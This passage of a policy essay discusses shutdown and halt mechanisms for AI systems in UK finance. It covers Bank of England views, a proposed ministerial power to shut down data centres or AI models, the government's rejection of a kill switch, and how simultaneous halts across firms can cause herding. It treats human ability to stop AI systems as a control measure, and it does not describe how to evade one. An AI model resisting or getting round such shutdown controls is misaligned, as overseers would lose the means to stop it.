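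Breeden's idea of "enhanced recovery" is a response to cyberattacks, not faulty models. She asked, without answering, whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Power Banking, a programme Ukraine launched in 2022 to keep banking services going through blackouts. She also left open whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed.

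In August, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, discussed recovery in a letter he wrote as chair of the FSB to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He urged preparation for several firms or suppliers failing at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026).

If banks could take over each other's basic functions, they could do so during a halt as well as after an attack. The second bank would need enough staff to serve the first bank's customers, and it would need their balances and payment instructions in a form its systems could read. But a separate backup can undo a halt if it starts automatically.

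Bailey's article of September 30 is about a different subject. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) presented it as a call for a kill switch, while *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) presented it as a call for testing.

The passages that Ingham (2026) quotes in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* support Harding's reading and do not mention a kill switch. Bailey was writing about the most advanced AI models, which he said were improving themselves. He wanted "rigorous model testing" before and after release to ensure that people can intervene effectively. He thought formal regulation might come later but was the wrong place to start.

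The article does not require a lender to install anything, but a lender could apply the same idea to its suppliers by asking for the results of tests in which someone tried to stop the model mid-task.

### The UK's proposed power over data centres

A government could go further and shut down the building where an AI system runs. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill under which regulations could allow a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it (Sobel, 2026, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*).

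The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer systems. The failure would also have to pose a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The amendment contains many parts of a shutdown protocol. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Breaking these requirements would be an offence. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

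Eleven MPs from several parties joined Sobel in sponsoring the amendment, and the campaign group ControlAI, which published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked with Sobel on it. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated it alongside other amendments on June 16. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

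The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on September 11. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

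On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment, aimed at understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. These powers are very different from a power to shut down, so UK firms are unlikely to face an order like Sobel's soon.

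Another objection is that closing a building stops too much. A-Team Insight points out that trading, settlement and record-keeping systems may share the same infrastructure. A shutdown could interrupt them while the AI system carried on in another region. The objection is weaker if the AI runs mainly in one place. A-Team Insight accepts that a shutdown order could then work, for example by stopping a model's training.

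Sobel's text partly meets the objection, because the minister could order the shutdown of one AI system and leave the rest of the building running. But the operator could obey only if it knew which servers and connections the system used. If the operator didn't know, the minister would have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and cutting off many unrelated businesses.

The invented lender would most likely be one of those businesses. If its loan software shared a building with the targeted system, its payouts would stop too. The lender would pass its limit on delayed loans in under six hours, while the building might stay closed for days. It should therefore keep its payout fallback, logs and the controls for halting its own software in a different building.

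In that situation the lender would want automatic failover to work, because nothing is wrong with its software. But if the order named the lender's own system, failover could restart that system in another region after the government had told the lender to stop it. The person on call has to find out which kind of order it is before changing the failover setting.

### When many firms stop at once

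A halt that is sensible for one firm can do harm if many firms order it at once. Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify market swings if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. The Bank told Parliament in the spring that its tests would focus on this kind of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Kill switches can cause herding too, because firms that buy the same model and data feed, and copy their thresholds from the same guidance, will tend to stop at the same time.

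In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes after a large automated sale of futures. A joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator that September described how many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check whether it was safe to continue. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares traded for a penny.

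The futures exchange's software paused trading for everyone for five seconds, which helped end the fall in futures prices. When some buyers stop on their own, sellers keep selling, but a market-wide pause stops both sides and gives buyers time to return. This is the best argument for the kind of guardrail Breeden mentioned.

Firms can set their triggers at different levels, but this helps only if the levels are far enough apart. Suppose ten firms trade a share, and the first stops when the price has fallen by 3%, the second at 4%, and so on up to 12%. If each firm that stops pushes the price down by another 0.6 percentage points, a 3% fall stops only the first firm and the price settles 3.6% down. With a push of 1.2 points, the fall reaches 4.2% and the second firm stops, which takes the fall to 5.4%, and so on until all ten have stopped.

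Lending has a slower version of this problem. Suppose a recession makes applicants riskier, and the refusal rate at ten lenders like the invented one rises from 30% to 34%. The rise sets off alarms on all their charts within a few hours, although the software is working properly. If all ten ordered a full halt, their underwriters could decide only 24,000 of the 120,000 daily applications. New lending would fall by about 80% at a time when many households needed it.

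Simultaneous halts also weaken the argument that, because applicants can go elsewhere, deciding new applications is not an important service. If one of the ten lenders halts, the other nine can take its 9,600 undecided applications a day with about 9% more work each, but applicants have nowhere else to go if all ten halt.

Letting faulty systems run at the same time can be just as bad. If all ten lenders use the same broken payroll feed, an applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses will probably be refused by the others too. The table compares three responses to the smaller payroll fault, which causes 20 wrongful refusals an hour at each lender. It leaves out the underwriters' own mistakes.

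| What all ten lenders do | Wrongful refusals a day | Applications added to the queue each day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep running | 4,800 | 0 |
| Halt everything | 0 | 96,000 |
| Send only applications without an income to underwriters | 0 | 0 |

The partial halt works because it sends the underwriters only about 7,000 applications a day, well within their capacity. When the cause is unclear, holding refusals while approvals continue also keeps credit available, even if every lender does it. As with a single lender, this can continue for only a night or so before the underwriters fall behind.

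Trading firms have less room for compromise because a faulty program can lose millions of dollars a minute. A firm that knows its program is faulty should stop it, whatever other firms are doing. A program that trades by mistake does not provide dependable liquidity, and the one at Knight pushed prices away from where they should have been.

Triggers that respond to conditions all firms share, such as falling prices or rising refusals, are more dangerous because they can stop many healthy systems at once. A trigger based on a firm's own malfunction, such as missing data or more orders going out than came in, stops many firms together only if they share the fault. Firms should therefore use automatic full halts mainly when there is evidence of their own malfunction. When prices fall, a trading firm could first reduce the size of its orders and have a person look for a fault.

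A firm cannot see how many others are stopping, but a shared supplier often can. When the lender calls the supplier about a broken feed, the lender should ask whether others have the same problem. It should also name the supplier in its first report to the supervisor. Under DORA, that report may arrive four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, which is early enough to help with a backlog of loan applications but far too late for a market that falls in minutes.

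Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely and to improve their stress tests for it. Seers cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, but that figure does not show how many depend on the same model or stop at the same threshold. Supervisors could find out by asking firms to list their models, data feeds, cloud regions and triggers in a common format, then testing what would happen if every firm that shared an entry halted on the same morning.
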